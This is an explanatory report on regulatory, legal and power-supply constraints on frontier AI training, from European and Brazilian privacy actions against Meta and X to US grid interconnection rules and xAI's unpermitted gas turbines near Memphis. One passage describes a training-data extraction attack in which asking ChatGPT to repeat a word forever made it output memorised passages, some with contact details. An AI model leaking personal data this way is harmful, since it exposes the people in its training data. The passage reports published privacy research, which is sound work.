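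In 2024 Meta planned to train its language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe, citing legitimate interest as its legal basis. Users could object, but privacy groups complained that the process for objecting was obscure and that people should have to opt in. In June, shortly before the planned start, Ireland's Data Protection Commission persuaded Meta to pause. It issued no order and did not find that Meta had broken the law.

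The pause lasted until May 2025. In the meantime, Meta rewrote its notices, made objecting easier, and added measures to strip identifying details from the data and filter the model's output, as Cross-Border Data Forum reports. Meta then resumed training on the same legal basis, and a Cologne court declined to stop it.

Meta kept training models during the pause on using European posts, and released Llama 4, a new generation of its language models, in April 2025, before the pause ended. The pause affected European users more directly. Meta said in June 2024 that it could not yet launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe because the product would be second-rate without local data. It launched a text version there in March 2025, before it resumed training on European posts. Meta evidently did not need the data to offer the assistant, though the product may have been worse without it.

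### X and Grok

On May 7, 2024, X started using its European users' public posts to train xAI's chatbot, Grok. The Data Protection Commission asked X to stop processing the posts and to postpone the next version of Grok. X refused both requests, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024).

The regulator then used an Irish law that lets it ask the High Court for an urgent order suspending, restricting or prohibiting the use of personal data. It was the first lead authority in Europe to do so. It argued that X's processing breached the GDPR. X denied this and called the proposed orders "draconian." At the hearing on August 8, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between May 7 and August 1, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

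The judge, Leonie Reynolds, considered the matter urgent. She observed that X seemed to accept that extra safeguards were necessary, but had introduced them months after the processing began and had not given them to all users at once. The Data Protection Commission (2024) included her remarks in its statement of September 4. X had deleted the posts by that date, when it made its undertaking permanent and the case ended.

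X had to delete the data but not any model it had already trained on it. The judge noted that X seemed to be using the posts to train the first version of Grok, and xAI released Grok-2 on August 13, five days after X agreed to the suspension. If the posts had already influenced either model, deleting X's copy would not have removed that influence. The agreement also avoided a ruling on whether X had broken the law, so it gave other developers little guidance.

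### Brazil's order against Meta

Brazil has its own privacy law, modeled partly on the GDPR, but it does not assign foreign companies to another country's regulator. On July 2, 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to suspend the part of its new privacy policy that allowed it to train AI on Brazilians' posts. The policy had been in force for less than a week. Meta faced a fine of 50,000 reais, then about $9,000, for each day of noncompliance, a trivial amount for a company of its size.

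The ANPD doubted that legitimate interest was a proper ground for this use, especially where posts could reveal sensitive information. It also found that Meta had explained the change poorly, made it unnecessarily hard to object, and included children's data without adequate protection.

Meta stopped using the data and, in mid-July, suspended some of its generative AI features in Brazil. On August 30 the ANPD lifted its order after approving a plan under which Meta would notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simpler objection form to users and nonusers, and exclude data from the accounts of people under 18. The suspension had lasted about two months. Meta kept legitimate interest as its legal basis for using the data while the authority continued to examine the matter.

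| Case | Length of interruption | Training stopped? | Data left out | Product withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in Italy, 2023 | About four weeks | No | Data of people who later objected, in future training | ChatGPT in Italy |
| Meta in the EU, 2024–2025 | About 11 months | No; training on other data continued | European adults' public posts | Meta AI, until March 2025 |
| X in the EU, 2024 | Permanent for data processed from May 7 to August 1 | No; use of these posts ended | European users' public posts from that period | None |
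| Meta in Brazil, 2024 | About two months | No; training on other data continued | Brazilian users' posts | Some generative AI features in Brazil |

These outcomes differed largely because of the kind of data involved. Meta and X held posts from their own users, with account records showing each user's country, so they could leave out one region and train on the rest. Text scraped from the open web has no such label. To exclude every European from a web dataset, a developer would need to identify people and guess where they live, or remove personal information about everyone. OpenAI could block Italian internet addresses far more easily than it could remove Italians' data from a training set.

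A regulator could go further and require a developer that trains on scraped text to show a valid legal ground for using the data of every European in the dataset before offering the model in Europe. A developer that failed to do so could still sell the model elsewhere. The regulator could stop the training run itself only if it had jurisdiction before the run began and the developer valued the European market more than the model.

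### When a trained model contains personal data

On the day the Grok case ended, the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the EDPB for the opinion that became Opinion 28/2024, because it needed to know whether a model remains subject to the GDPR after training. A file of posts contains personal data, but some developers argued that a trained model is anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, because it consists of numbers that no one can read as statements about anybody.

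The EDPB rejected that as a general rule. A model can absorb personal data into its parameters, and it is not anonymous if someone can extract that data by means they are reasonably likely to use. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it through a query, intentionally or not.

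This standard is hard for a large language model to meet. The EDPB cites research including the 2023 study *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while, the model began to reproduce passages from its training data. With about $200 of queries, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, some of which contained people's contact details. OpenAI could block that request, but blocking known attacks doesn't show that a model can resist others.

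An authority that receives a claim that a model is anonymous should examine how the company chose and filtered its sources, whether it trained in ways that reduce memorization, and how it tested the result. Differential privacy, for example, adds measured noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the model. The authority should also consider who has access, since a model available only to employees may need less testing than one that anybody can download. Filters on a chatbot's answers can make it less likely that someone will extract personal data through queries, but they do not protect against someone who holds the parameters, so developers that publish their parameters will find anonymity harder to prove.

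The consequences of training on personal data without a legal ground depend on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, and the company that unlawfully trained it also offers it, the earlier breach counts against the company when an authority assesses whether the current use is lawful, but does not automatically make that use unlawful.

A different company that adopts the model must check for itself where the training data came from. It cannot plausibly claim ignorance if a regulator or court has already found a breach. A finding against a developer therefore has some effect on its customers, who may prefer a supplier without that problem.

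If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training does not make later use unlawful. The authority can still act against the original training. The EDPB says it may fine the company, temporarily limit processing, or order the company to erase the data it used unlawfully. Where partial erasure is impossible, the authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, if that is proportionate. It should weigh the seriousness of the breach and the risk to people against the volume of data and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible, and it may consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

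The opinion confirms that European regulators may order a company to delete a model, but it gives developers several arguments against deletion. The feasibility argument grows stronger as models become larger and more expensive. European authorities have ordered companies to delete data more often than models. French and Greek regulators, for example, ordered the facial recognition company Clearview AI to delete biometric data it had collected illegally, according to Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026). The article also notes that the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would explicitly recognize legitimate interest as a possible ground for some uses of personal data in AI.

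### Orders to delete a model

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but since 2019 its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to destroy models, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and a separate law on children's online privacy. It reasons that a company should not keep what it built with data it obtained wrongfully.

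In 2019, the FTC for the first time ordered a company to delete algorithms as well as the data they were derived from. The company was Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested data from Facebook users under false pretenses. It had already gone bankrupt, so the order had little practical effect.

In 2021, the photo storage company Everalbum settled with the FTC, which alleged that it had misled users of its Ever app about when it applied facial recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had also used faces from users' photos to develop recognition technology that it sold to businesses. The settlement required it to delete the models and algorithms it had developed in whole or in part with those users' data. The company, by then renamed Paravision, said that its latest model already used none of the Ever photos,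 and it stayed in business with that model after losing the older ones.

Later orders imposed similar terms on the diet company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, which had collected children's data through an app without proper parental consent, and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Most of these orders came from settlements, so courts have rarely had to decide how far the remedy extends.

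Ordering the deletion of a frontier model would be much harder, partly because such a model combines so much data. Everalbum trained on a limited set of faces from known sources. Meta trained Llama 3.1, its leading model of 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Someone who has written 10,000 words online would account for less than a billionth of them. Under a rule that covers any model built "in whole or in part" with wrongly obtained data, that person's text, if wrongly obtained, would be enough to require deleting the model. A European authority applying the EDPB's proportionality test would almost certainly not order deletion over one person's text, though it might over a whole platform's posts.

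The only sure way for a developer to remove data from a trained model is to train again without it. Researchers have proposed methods that need less computation, known as machine unlearning, which adjust a finished model so that it no longer produces certain information. But the information may remain recoverable. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied several such methods and then retrained the model on some of the facts the methods were meant to remove. The model regained 88 percent of its earlier accuracy on other facts from the same set that were not used in the retraining. A regulator that accepted unlearning as a substitute for deletion would therefore need to test more than the model's ordinary answers.

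The time needed to retrain a deleted model depends on the model's age. At the rates worked out earlier for a one-gigawatt site, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take just under three days, plus the later stages of training and testing. A leading developer could absorb that delay. If the original run had occupied the whole site for 100 days, repeating it would take up the company's best computing capacity for another 100 days, or an equivalent amount elsewhere, while competitors trained their next models. An order to delete such a model would delay a developer far more than any of the interruptions in Italy, Ireland or Brazil did.

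Copies and derivatives also complicate orders against a model. Once a company has published a model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama, it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. Developers also train new models on text that older models produce. An order that covered all these later models could extend to most of a company's products, while one that covered only the original might leave the company with much of the original's value.

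The most serious obstacle may be how long investigations take. The Garante announced its concerns about ChatGPT in March 2023 and reached its final decision in November 2024. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5, which ran the free service at the time of the original order, so an order to delete it would have removed an obsolete product. Deletion would set a company back only if the regulator acted while the model was still among the company's best, probably with the urgent powers that Ireland used against X and on evidence it could gather in weeks.

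## 2024 to mid-2026: the wait for a grid connection

While Meta and X were negotiating with privacy regulators in 2024, they and their competitors were waiting for electricity. A data center can be built in one to two years, but a utility often needs longer to supply the power. Utilities, grid operators and their regulators therefore strongly influenced when and where new clusters could start.

### From request to power

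The process for connecting a large load to the grid differs from one utility to the next. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission in most of the United States, describes the process used in PJM in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). A developer there usually starts by telling the local utility that owns the lines how much power it wants, where and by when. The developer typically also pays toward the cost of studying the request. In the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, the application fee is $10,000 and the study deposit is $100,000, with another $200,000 if the site needs a more detailed study.

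Engineers then add the data center to a computer model of the grid. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, whether voltage would stay within limits, and whether the grid would recover if equipment failed. A more detailed study simulates events lasting thousandths of a second. In July 2024, a fault on a line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost at once, and the grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand. A sudden loss that large can push voltage and frequency too high.

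The study produces a list of upgrades, such as a new substation or a heavier line. Data centers usually buy power as retail customers of a local utility, and in PJM that utility can add the cost of their local upgrades to the transmission rates that everyone in its zone pays. PJM divides the cost of larger regional projects among zones, partly by their share of demand and partly by how much they use the new line. Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in Virginia, mostly from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. That is $1.2 billion per gigawatt, or about 3 percent of the cost of building a one-gigawatt AI data center. A developer could pay all of it without changing its plans much, but households would notice their share on their bills.

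The region also needs enough power plants, but in PJM a shortage does not by itself keep a data center off the grid. PJM's independent market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to confirm that PJM could make large customers wait. FERC denied it in March 2026, partly because PJM is required to identify shortfalls but not to solve them, RTO Insider reports.

Finally, the developer signs a contract, often with a minimum monthly charge and a penalty for leaving early. The utility builds the upgrades and switches on the supply, usually in stages as the campus grows.

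In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, told developers that connecting a data center of more than 100 megawatts could take up to seven years. Developers who applied around Dublin after Ireland's 2021 rules faced a wait of about six years. In Santa Clara, California, two finished data centers with nearly 100 megawatts of capacity stood empty in late 2025, and the city's utility did not expect to complete its upgrades until 2028. Studying how a new data center would affect the grid is a small part of such waits. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, allows 90 days for this study, while obtaining transformers and building power lines takes years.

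### Requests that nobody intends to build

By November 2025, developers had asked ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to connect more than 200 gigawatts of large loads, more than twice its record peak demand of about 85 gigawatts. Much of the requested load will never be built, because developers planning a single campus apply to several utilities when they don't know which will connect them fastest. Speculators also apply, because a promised connection raises the price of land.

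Applying for a connection costs very little compared with building. SPP's fee and deposits total $310,000, less than a thousandth of 1 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt site. But each request takes up engineers' time, and a proposed campus that nobody will build can appear to take up capacity on a line that a real one needs. When the developer of such a project withdraws, the utility may have to restudy the requests behind it. Utilities may also build for demand that never arrives and make their other customers pay for it.

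In Ohio, the queue for grid connections shrank by more than half after applicants had to commit money. The utility AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centers in March 2023. In July 2025 state regulators approved terms that require large new data centers to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Requests to the utility fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13.

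PJM's own forecasts have also shrunk. It had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 megawatts of new generation, mainly to serve data centers. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Forecasts of AI demand therefore depend heavily on how a utility counts requests.

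### The 2024 forecasts

Several people close to the industry predicted in 2024 that electricity would soon limit training. In April, Mark Zuckerberg said that nobody had yet built a one-gigawatt training cluster, and that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. In June, *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, projected that the largest cluster would need about 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 in 2028 and 100 in 2030. Aschenbrenner thought power was probably the tightest supply constraint, but that American natural gas could meet the need. In August, Epoch AI's study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that a single campus could supply 1 to 5 gigawatts for a training run by 2030. It projected that power and chip manufacturing would limit training before data did.

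By late 2026, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle had each passed one gigawatt of IT power. This matched Aschenbrenner's first milestone and reached the bottom of Epoch AI's range about four years early. The 10-gigawatt milestone may come later than Aschenbrenner expected, since the trend Ostrovsky reports would reach it around 2030. Power constraints have changed how companies build but have not yet stopped training runs from growing.

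### Whether money can shorten the wait

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power was unlikely to become a serious bottleneck for AI in the United States, because developers can afford to pay far more for it. Electricity makes up roughly a tenth of the cost of running an AI data center.

The costs given earlier imply a similar share for electricity. A site with one gigawatt of IT power needs about 1.3 gigawatts in total and draws perhaps 70 percent of that on average, or 8 million megawatt-hours a year. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs about $480 million. Spreading the $26 billion for servers and networking over five years, and the remaining $12 billion of construction cost over 15 years, adds $6 billion a year before interest. Electricity is then about 7 percent of the annual cost, and tripling its price would raise that cost by about 15 percent.

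Six months of depreciation on idle servers costs $2.6 billion, enough to cover the extra cost of triple-priced electricity for nearly three years. A company with servers and nowhere else to run them is therefore better off buying expensive power now than waiting six months for cheap power.

People who expect a bottleneck respond that higher bids do not immediately produce more equipment. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of turbines. It planned to increase output to about 20 gigawatts a year in 2026, so a new customer could expect to wait about four years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. A new long-distance transmission line can take a decade. In November 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive,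 said the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in.

Buyers have turned to small engines, converted jet engines and fuel cells, which cost more per unit of electricity than large turbines but arrive sooner. The fuel cell maker Bloom Energy planned to double its production capacity to 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026. That output is useful for one campus but small compared with the 30 gigawatts that PJM expected data centers to add to its peak demand between 2024 and 2030.

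While turbine production is fixed, a company that outbids another for a turbine gets it sooner, and the other company waits. Spending more therefore does more to keep the richest developers on schedule than to increase the total supply, at least for a few years. Since those developers do most frontier training, the argument from cost has held up better so far, and the largest sites have kept growing. Meta's unpowered tents at Prometheus are evidence against that argument, since Meta had the money.

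### Power from the site or the plant next door

A company that generates power on site can avoid much of the interconnection process, but it must then provide the reliability a grid normally supplies. A one-gigawatt site that runs on ten 100-megawatt turbines loses a tenth of its power whenever one fails or is shut down for maintenance, so its builder may install twelve.

Training is hard to power with a few turbines because the chips work in step. When they pause together to exchange results or save progress, demand drops sharply and then jumps back. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3 in 2024. A few turbines can't absorb these swings as easily as a large grid can, so companies add batteries or run meaningless calculations on waiting chips to keep power use steady. Turbines also need air permits, which are the subject of the dispute over xAI's turbines near Memphis.

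A company can instead build beside an existing power plant, which is called co-location. The plant already has a grid connection and staff, but other customers may lose power they relied on, and the data center may still need the grid when the plant shuts down. In November 2024, FERC rejected a proposal to let Amazon's data center beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania draw 480 megawatts directly from the plant instead of 300. After the refusal, Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen, restructured the deal. In June 2025 they agreed on up to 1,920 megawatts, four times the rejected amount, delivered through the grid.

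### Accepting cuts in supply

Utilities build for the few hours of the year when demand is highest, so most of the time their systems have capacity to spare. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, published in February 2025, Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand that capacity could serve if the new users agreed to curtailment. They took the hourly demand of 22 regions covering about 95 percent of the country's peak load, added a constant new load, and assumed the new users would cut back whenever the total rose above the existing seasonal peak.

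| Share of the new load's annual electricity cut | New load the grid could serve | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

The middle figure is nearly five times the total power of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's inventory. A developer that gave up 0.5 percent of its electricity would lose less than two days of full-power computing a year, or about 12 hours of a 100-day run. If this brought the connection forward by even a month, the developer would gain more computing time than it would lose in over a decade.

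The estimate leaves out transmission limits within each region, which are often why a particular site has to wait. A region may have 5 gigawatts to spare on a mild afternoon but lack a line that can carry 500 megawatts to one county. The estimate is therefore best read as an upper bound on what curtailment could free up quickly. The usable amount depends on where companies build.

The technology for cutting power use already exists on a small scale. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, Emerald AI reduced the power use of 256 AI chips by 25 percent for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs. The same year, Google agreed with two utilities to reduce machine learning work when their grids were short of power. A large synchronized training run is harder to slow down, because chips that lose power hold up the rest unless the developer removes them from the job. A cloud company that has promised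 a developer near-constant service also cannot offer the utility frequent cuts without renegotiating its contract.

Utilities have not always taken a developer's offer to cut back into account. Several companies told FERC that utilities study a flexible data center as if it would draw full power when the grid is most strained. The developer then waits for upgrades that cutting back could have made unnecessary.

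### Training at several sites

A developer short of power at one campus can also split a training run between campuses. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. The main limit is how fast the sites can exchange results.

Suppose two one-gigawatt sites train a model with one trillion parameters. After each step, each site sends the other its proposed adjustments to the parameters. At two bytes per parameter, that is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If the model processes 60 million tokens per step, and each token takes about six operations per parameter, the step requires 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations. The two sites together need about 0.4 seconds for that at the rates worked out earlier. The exchange takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10 trillion bits per second, so the chips would be idle most of the time. At 100 trillion bits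 per second, it takes 0.16 seconds, and the sites can overlap most of it with computation.

Distance matters much less, because light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber. The developer mainly needs enough fiber, which costs little compared with a data center but requires its own permits and rights of way.

Developers can also have sites exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains separately for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. This cut communication about 500-fold in the original experiments, but those used small models. The sites' versions of the model can also drift apart between exchanges. In October 2025 Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt training run across about two dozen sites and judged it technically feasible. Developers still have reason to prefer a single campus because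 it is simpler to run and repair.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas was the first large state to write a statute for these customers. Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, and its main rules apply to new loads of 75 megawatts or more. An applicant must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that it controls the site, and provide financial security. It must also disclose any similar request it is pursuing elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or withdraw this one, but the law does not require it to disclose requests in other states.

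The applicant must also report its backup generators. When ERCOT is close to ordering rotating outages, it can require the site to run those generators or reduce its demand. Sites that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off during such outages. A large new customer that wants to take power directly from an existing plant needs approval from the state's utility commission, which has 180 days to decide and can attach conditions.

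A 74-megawatt data center would fall just below the general threshold but could repeat a recent frontier run of 10²⁶ operations in about 37 days.

On June 18, 2026, the commission approved "Batch Zero," in which ERCOT will study eligible requests together and divide the available capacity among them, instead of studying each request separately as it did before. Linklaters (2026), writing before the Texas pause of August 2026, expected the batch to start in summer 2026 and applications for the next one to open in summer 2027.

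### The federal orders

FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, while states regulate retail sales and decide where data centers and power plants may go. Connecting a large customer involves both federal and state jurisdiction, but until recently FERC left most regulation of these connections to the states. FERC has little authority over ERCOT, whose grid is largely separate from the rest of the country's.

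On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked a rarely used power to direct FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads. The proposal covered loads above 20 megawatts and asserted that FERC had jurisdiction over their connection to the transmission system. PJM (2025) warned that a centralized process would bring its own costs and delays, which could defeat the aim of connecting customers faster. It also insisted that local utilities remain part of the studies, because they own the equipment and know it best.

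FERC first acted on co-location. On December 18, 2025, it found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable because they did not make clear what a data center beside a power plant could buy from the grid, or on what terms. FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings* (2025) requires a choice among three services:

- Full service, in which PJM plans for the data center's entire demand. A customer can take interim service, subject to cuts, while it waits for upgrades.
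- Firm service up to a fixed amount. A data center that uses 800 megawatts might reserve 200 from the grid and get the rest from the plant.
- Non-firm service, which supplies grid power only when there is enough.

The smaller services reduce the upgrades PJM must build before the data center can open. In return, the customer must limit how much power it draws from the grid, even when the power plant next door fails. FERC largely upheld the order on June 18, 2026, according to National Law Review.

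That same day, it issued separate orders to the six grid operators under its jurisdiction: PJM, SPP, and those for the Midwest, California, New York and New England. These operators and their members serve nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand, according to Wilson and Li's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026). Each operator had 60 days to defend its rules or propose better ones. The orders themselves changed no rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, 2026). Analysts told Bloomberg Law that the approach also temporarily protected FERC from lawsuits over the reach of its authority (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026).

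The orders set out the terms FERC wanted for large loads, which would be defined as new customers of at least 50 megawatts connected at more than 69 kilovolts. Operators or utilities would accept applications continuously and finish each study within 60 to 90 days. Applicants would pay a nonrefundable fee, make larger commitments at each stage, and disclose similar requests. Before choosing a conventional upgrade, a utility would have to consider equipment that gets more capacity out of existing lines. Such equipment can often be in place within one to three years.

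FERC also suggested that grid operators should be able to disconnect a large load remotely in an emergency, and raised the possibility of limiting how fast its demand may change. SPP already has both rules. It limits changes in demand to 20 megawatts per minute, so a one-gigawatt cluster would need 50 minutes to go from idle to full power. When a training run crashes, the cluster's demand can drop by hundreds of megawatts within seconds, so a developer in SPP will probably need large batteries to comply.

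### PJM's setbacks and the November proposals

In the summer of 2026, PJM proposed to cut supply to some new data centers during shortages. According to POWER Magazine, the rule would have applied to loads of at least 50 megawatts that entered service after June 1, 2027, and counted certain affiliated facilities within a mile as one load. Customers without matching new generation would have lost power first, which would have let them connect before the region had enough power plants.

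On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan because it considered that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, as Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). British Columbia's appeal court had let a utility treat crypto miners differently because of how their demand affected the system. FERC was less receptive to a similar distinction between old and new customers, and it largely left the states to decide who loses power first.

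PJM had also postponed its emergency purchase of generation in September, after FERC approved only part of the plan. *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026) attributes the partial approval to concerns about who would pay. The Energy Department then urged PJM to track whether each large project opened, shrank or disappeared, so that the customers whose demand required new power plants would pay for them.

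The June orders allowed extensions of up to 90 days, and the operators used most or all of that time. All six filed proposals between November 13 and 19 (Gayed, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, 2026). PJM proposed to study requests from large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). A year is at least four times as long as FERC's target, but studying the requests together could reveal that a new plant and a new data center can share an upgrade or make one unnecessary. New England's plan would take effect on June 1, 2027 (Headwaters Wire, *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers*, 2026).

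| Rules | Loads covered | Cost to apply | Cuts in supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW or more | At least $100,000 | Mandatory in grid emergencies for sites connected after 2025 |
| SPP, in force | 50 MW or more above 69 kV; 10 MW or more on smaller lines | $10,000 fee; $100,000 to $300,000 deposit | Optional interim service, subject to cuts, for up to seven years |
| FERC's June 2026 guidance | 50 MW or more above 69 kV | Nonrefundable fee, with commitments that rise at each stage | New services for customers willing to limit their use |
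| New England, proposed | 50 MW or more above 60 kV | $50,000 fee; $150,000 deposit | Non-firm customers cut back when prices pass $250 per MWh |

Later in November, PJM and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, separately sent proposals to FERC on the reliability of computing loads. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) links the proposals to concern about data centers suddenly disconnecting from the grid, as data centers in Virginia did in 2024.

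FERC normally has 60 days to act on filings like those made in mid-November, so its first decisions are likely in January 2027. Wilson and Li expect the reforms to shorten the queues eventually but to have little immediate effect on data centers. The new rules will mostly affect newcomers, because FERC told the operators not to disrupt existing commercial arrangements. A developer that already has a contract for a gigawatt will usually keep its terms, while a competitor that applies next year will face higher commitments, closer monitoring and, in some regions, a greater chance of losing power in a shortage.

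## 2024 to 2026: gas turbines at Memphis and the Clean Air Act

A company that generates its own power can avoid waiting for a grid connection, but a large gas plant normally needs an air permit before construction starts. xAI, which SpaceX has since bought and renamed SpaceXAI, installed dozens of gas turbines at two sites in the Memphis area without such a permit. The lawsuit over the second site directly tests whether air pollution law can delay a frontier AI data center.

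### How a major-source permit works

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on how much of each common pollutant the outdoor air may contain. Each state writes a plan for staying within those limits. Once the EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it.

In 1977 Congress added stricter rules for major sources, which are new plants that could pollute heavily. A gas plant like xAI's, in a county that officially meets the air standards, is a major source if it could emit at least 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) against xAI, the builder of a major source must show by computer modeling that the plant will not push local pollution above the federal standards, and the public can comment on the application.

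The regulator then sets emission limits based on the best available control technology. These limits reflect the largest reduction the regulator judges the plant can achieve, given cost, energy use and other environmental effects. For gas turbines, the technology is usually selective catalytic reduction, in which the exhaust passes over a catalyst that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. These systems can remove more than 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

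The company may not start construction until it has the permit. Construction here means permanent physical work, such as laying foundations or underground pipes. The order matters because a regulator can easily ask for changes to a design on paper, but would find it much harder to refuse a permit for a finished plant that a data center depends on.

Private citizens can enforce these rules in federal court if the pollution harms them. For most violations they must give 60 days' notice before suing, and the EPA or the state can block the suit by diligently pursuing its own case. A judge can order the plant to stop and impose a penalty of up to $124,426 for each day of violation. Nearly all of the penalty goes to the US Treasury.

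### Twenty-seven turbines and the 250-ton threshold

Whether a plant is a major source depends on its potential to emit, the amount it would release if it ran at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of the year. Planning to run less lowers this figure only if the company accepts a limit regulators can enforce.

The complaint concerns 27 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. It estimates that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year:

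1,700 tons ÷ 250 tons ≈ 6.8 times the threshold

At full power the turbines would emit 250 tons in about 54 days, so xAI could not have limited their hours enough to stay below the threshold and still powered a data center. The plant would also emit about 580 tons of carbon monoxide, which exceeds the threshold for that pollutant, and about 19 tons of formaldehyde, which exceeds a separate 10-ton threshold.

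These are the plaintiffs' estimates, and xAI may dispute them, but the nitrogen oxides figure would have to be almost seven times too high to change the result.

Most of the nitrogen oxides come from the 13 larger turbines, because only the 14 smaller ones have catalytic controls. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (May 2026) reported six more turbines, which raised the estimate by about 775 tons, or 129 tons each. Two such turbines would emit enough to be a major source.

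### The first turbines in Memphis

In March 2024, an xAI subsidiary leased the site of Colossus 1, the company's first large data center. By August, 16 gas turbines with a total capacity of about 105 megawatts were powering it. The company kept adding turbines until March 31, 2025, when it had 35 with a total capacity of about 421 megawatts. According to the NAACP, neither xAI nor the subsidiary had applied for an air permit before running the first 16.

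The site is beside Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood. Residents and several groups, including the NAACP, packed public meetings and wrote hundreds of letters. In July 2025 Shelby County issued a permit for 15 turbines with catalytic controls and a combined limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about a third of the major-source threshold. By then turbines had been running there for about 11 months.

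The campaign and the permit left xAI with fewer and cleaner turbines, but they affected the data center less because xAI had already used the larger, unpermitted fleet to get its chips running. Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, told one meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1. The NAACP took this to mean more unpermitted turbines.

### Southaven

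In July 2025 another subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought land in Southaven, just across the state line and about a mile from Colossus 2. On July 25 Mayo told Mississippi's environmental department that xAI planned to run temporary turbines there. Four days later the department replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines were exempt from permits. It called them mobile because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and temporary because each would remain for less than 12 months. The first three were on site by August 1.

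News reports give different numbers of turbines, partly because xAI kept adding them and partly because some reports mix up the two sites. The plaintiffs' filings, which draw on aerial photographs and emails from xAI's consultants, give these figures:

| Date | Site | Turbines | Capacity | Potential nitrogen oxides per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Memphis | 16 | About 105 MW | Hundreds of tons |
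| March 31, 2025 | Memphis | 35 | 421 MW | Not given |
| October 31, 2025 | Southaven | 18 | About 400 MW | Not given |
| January 3, 2026 | Southaven | At least 27 | At least 495 MW | About 1,700 tons |
| April 14, 2026 | Southaven | 33 | Not given | About 2,500 tons |

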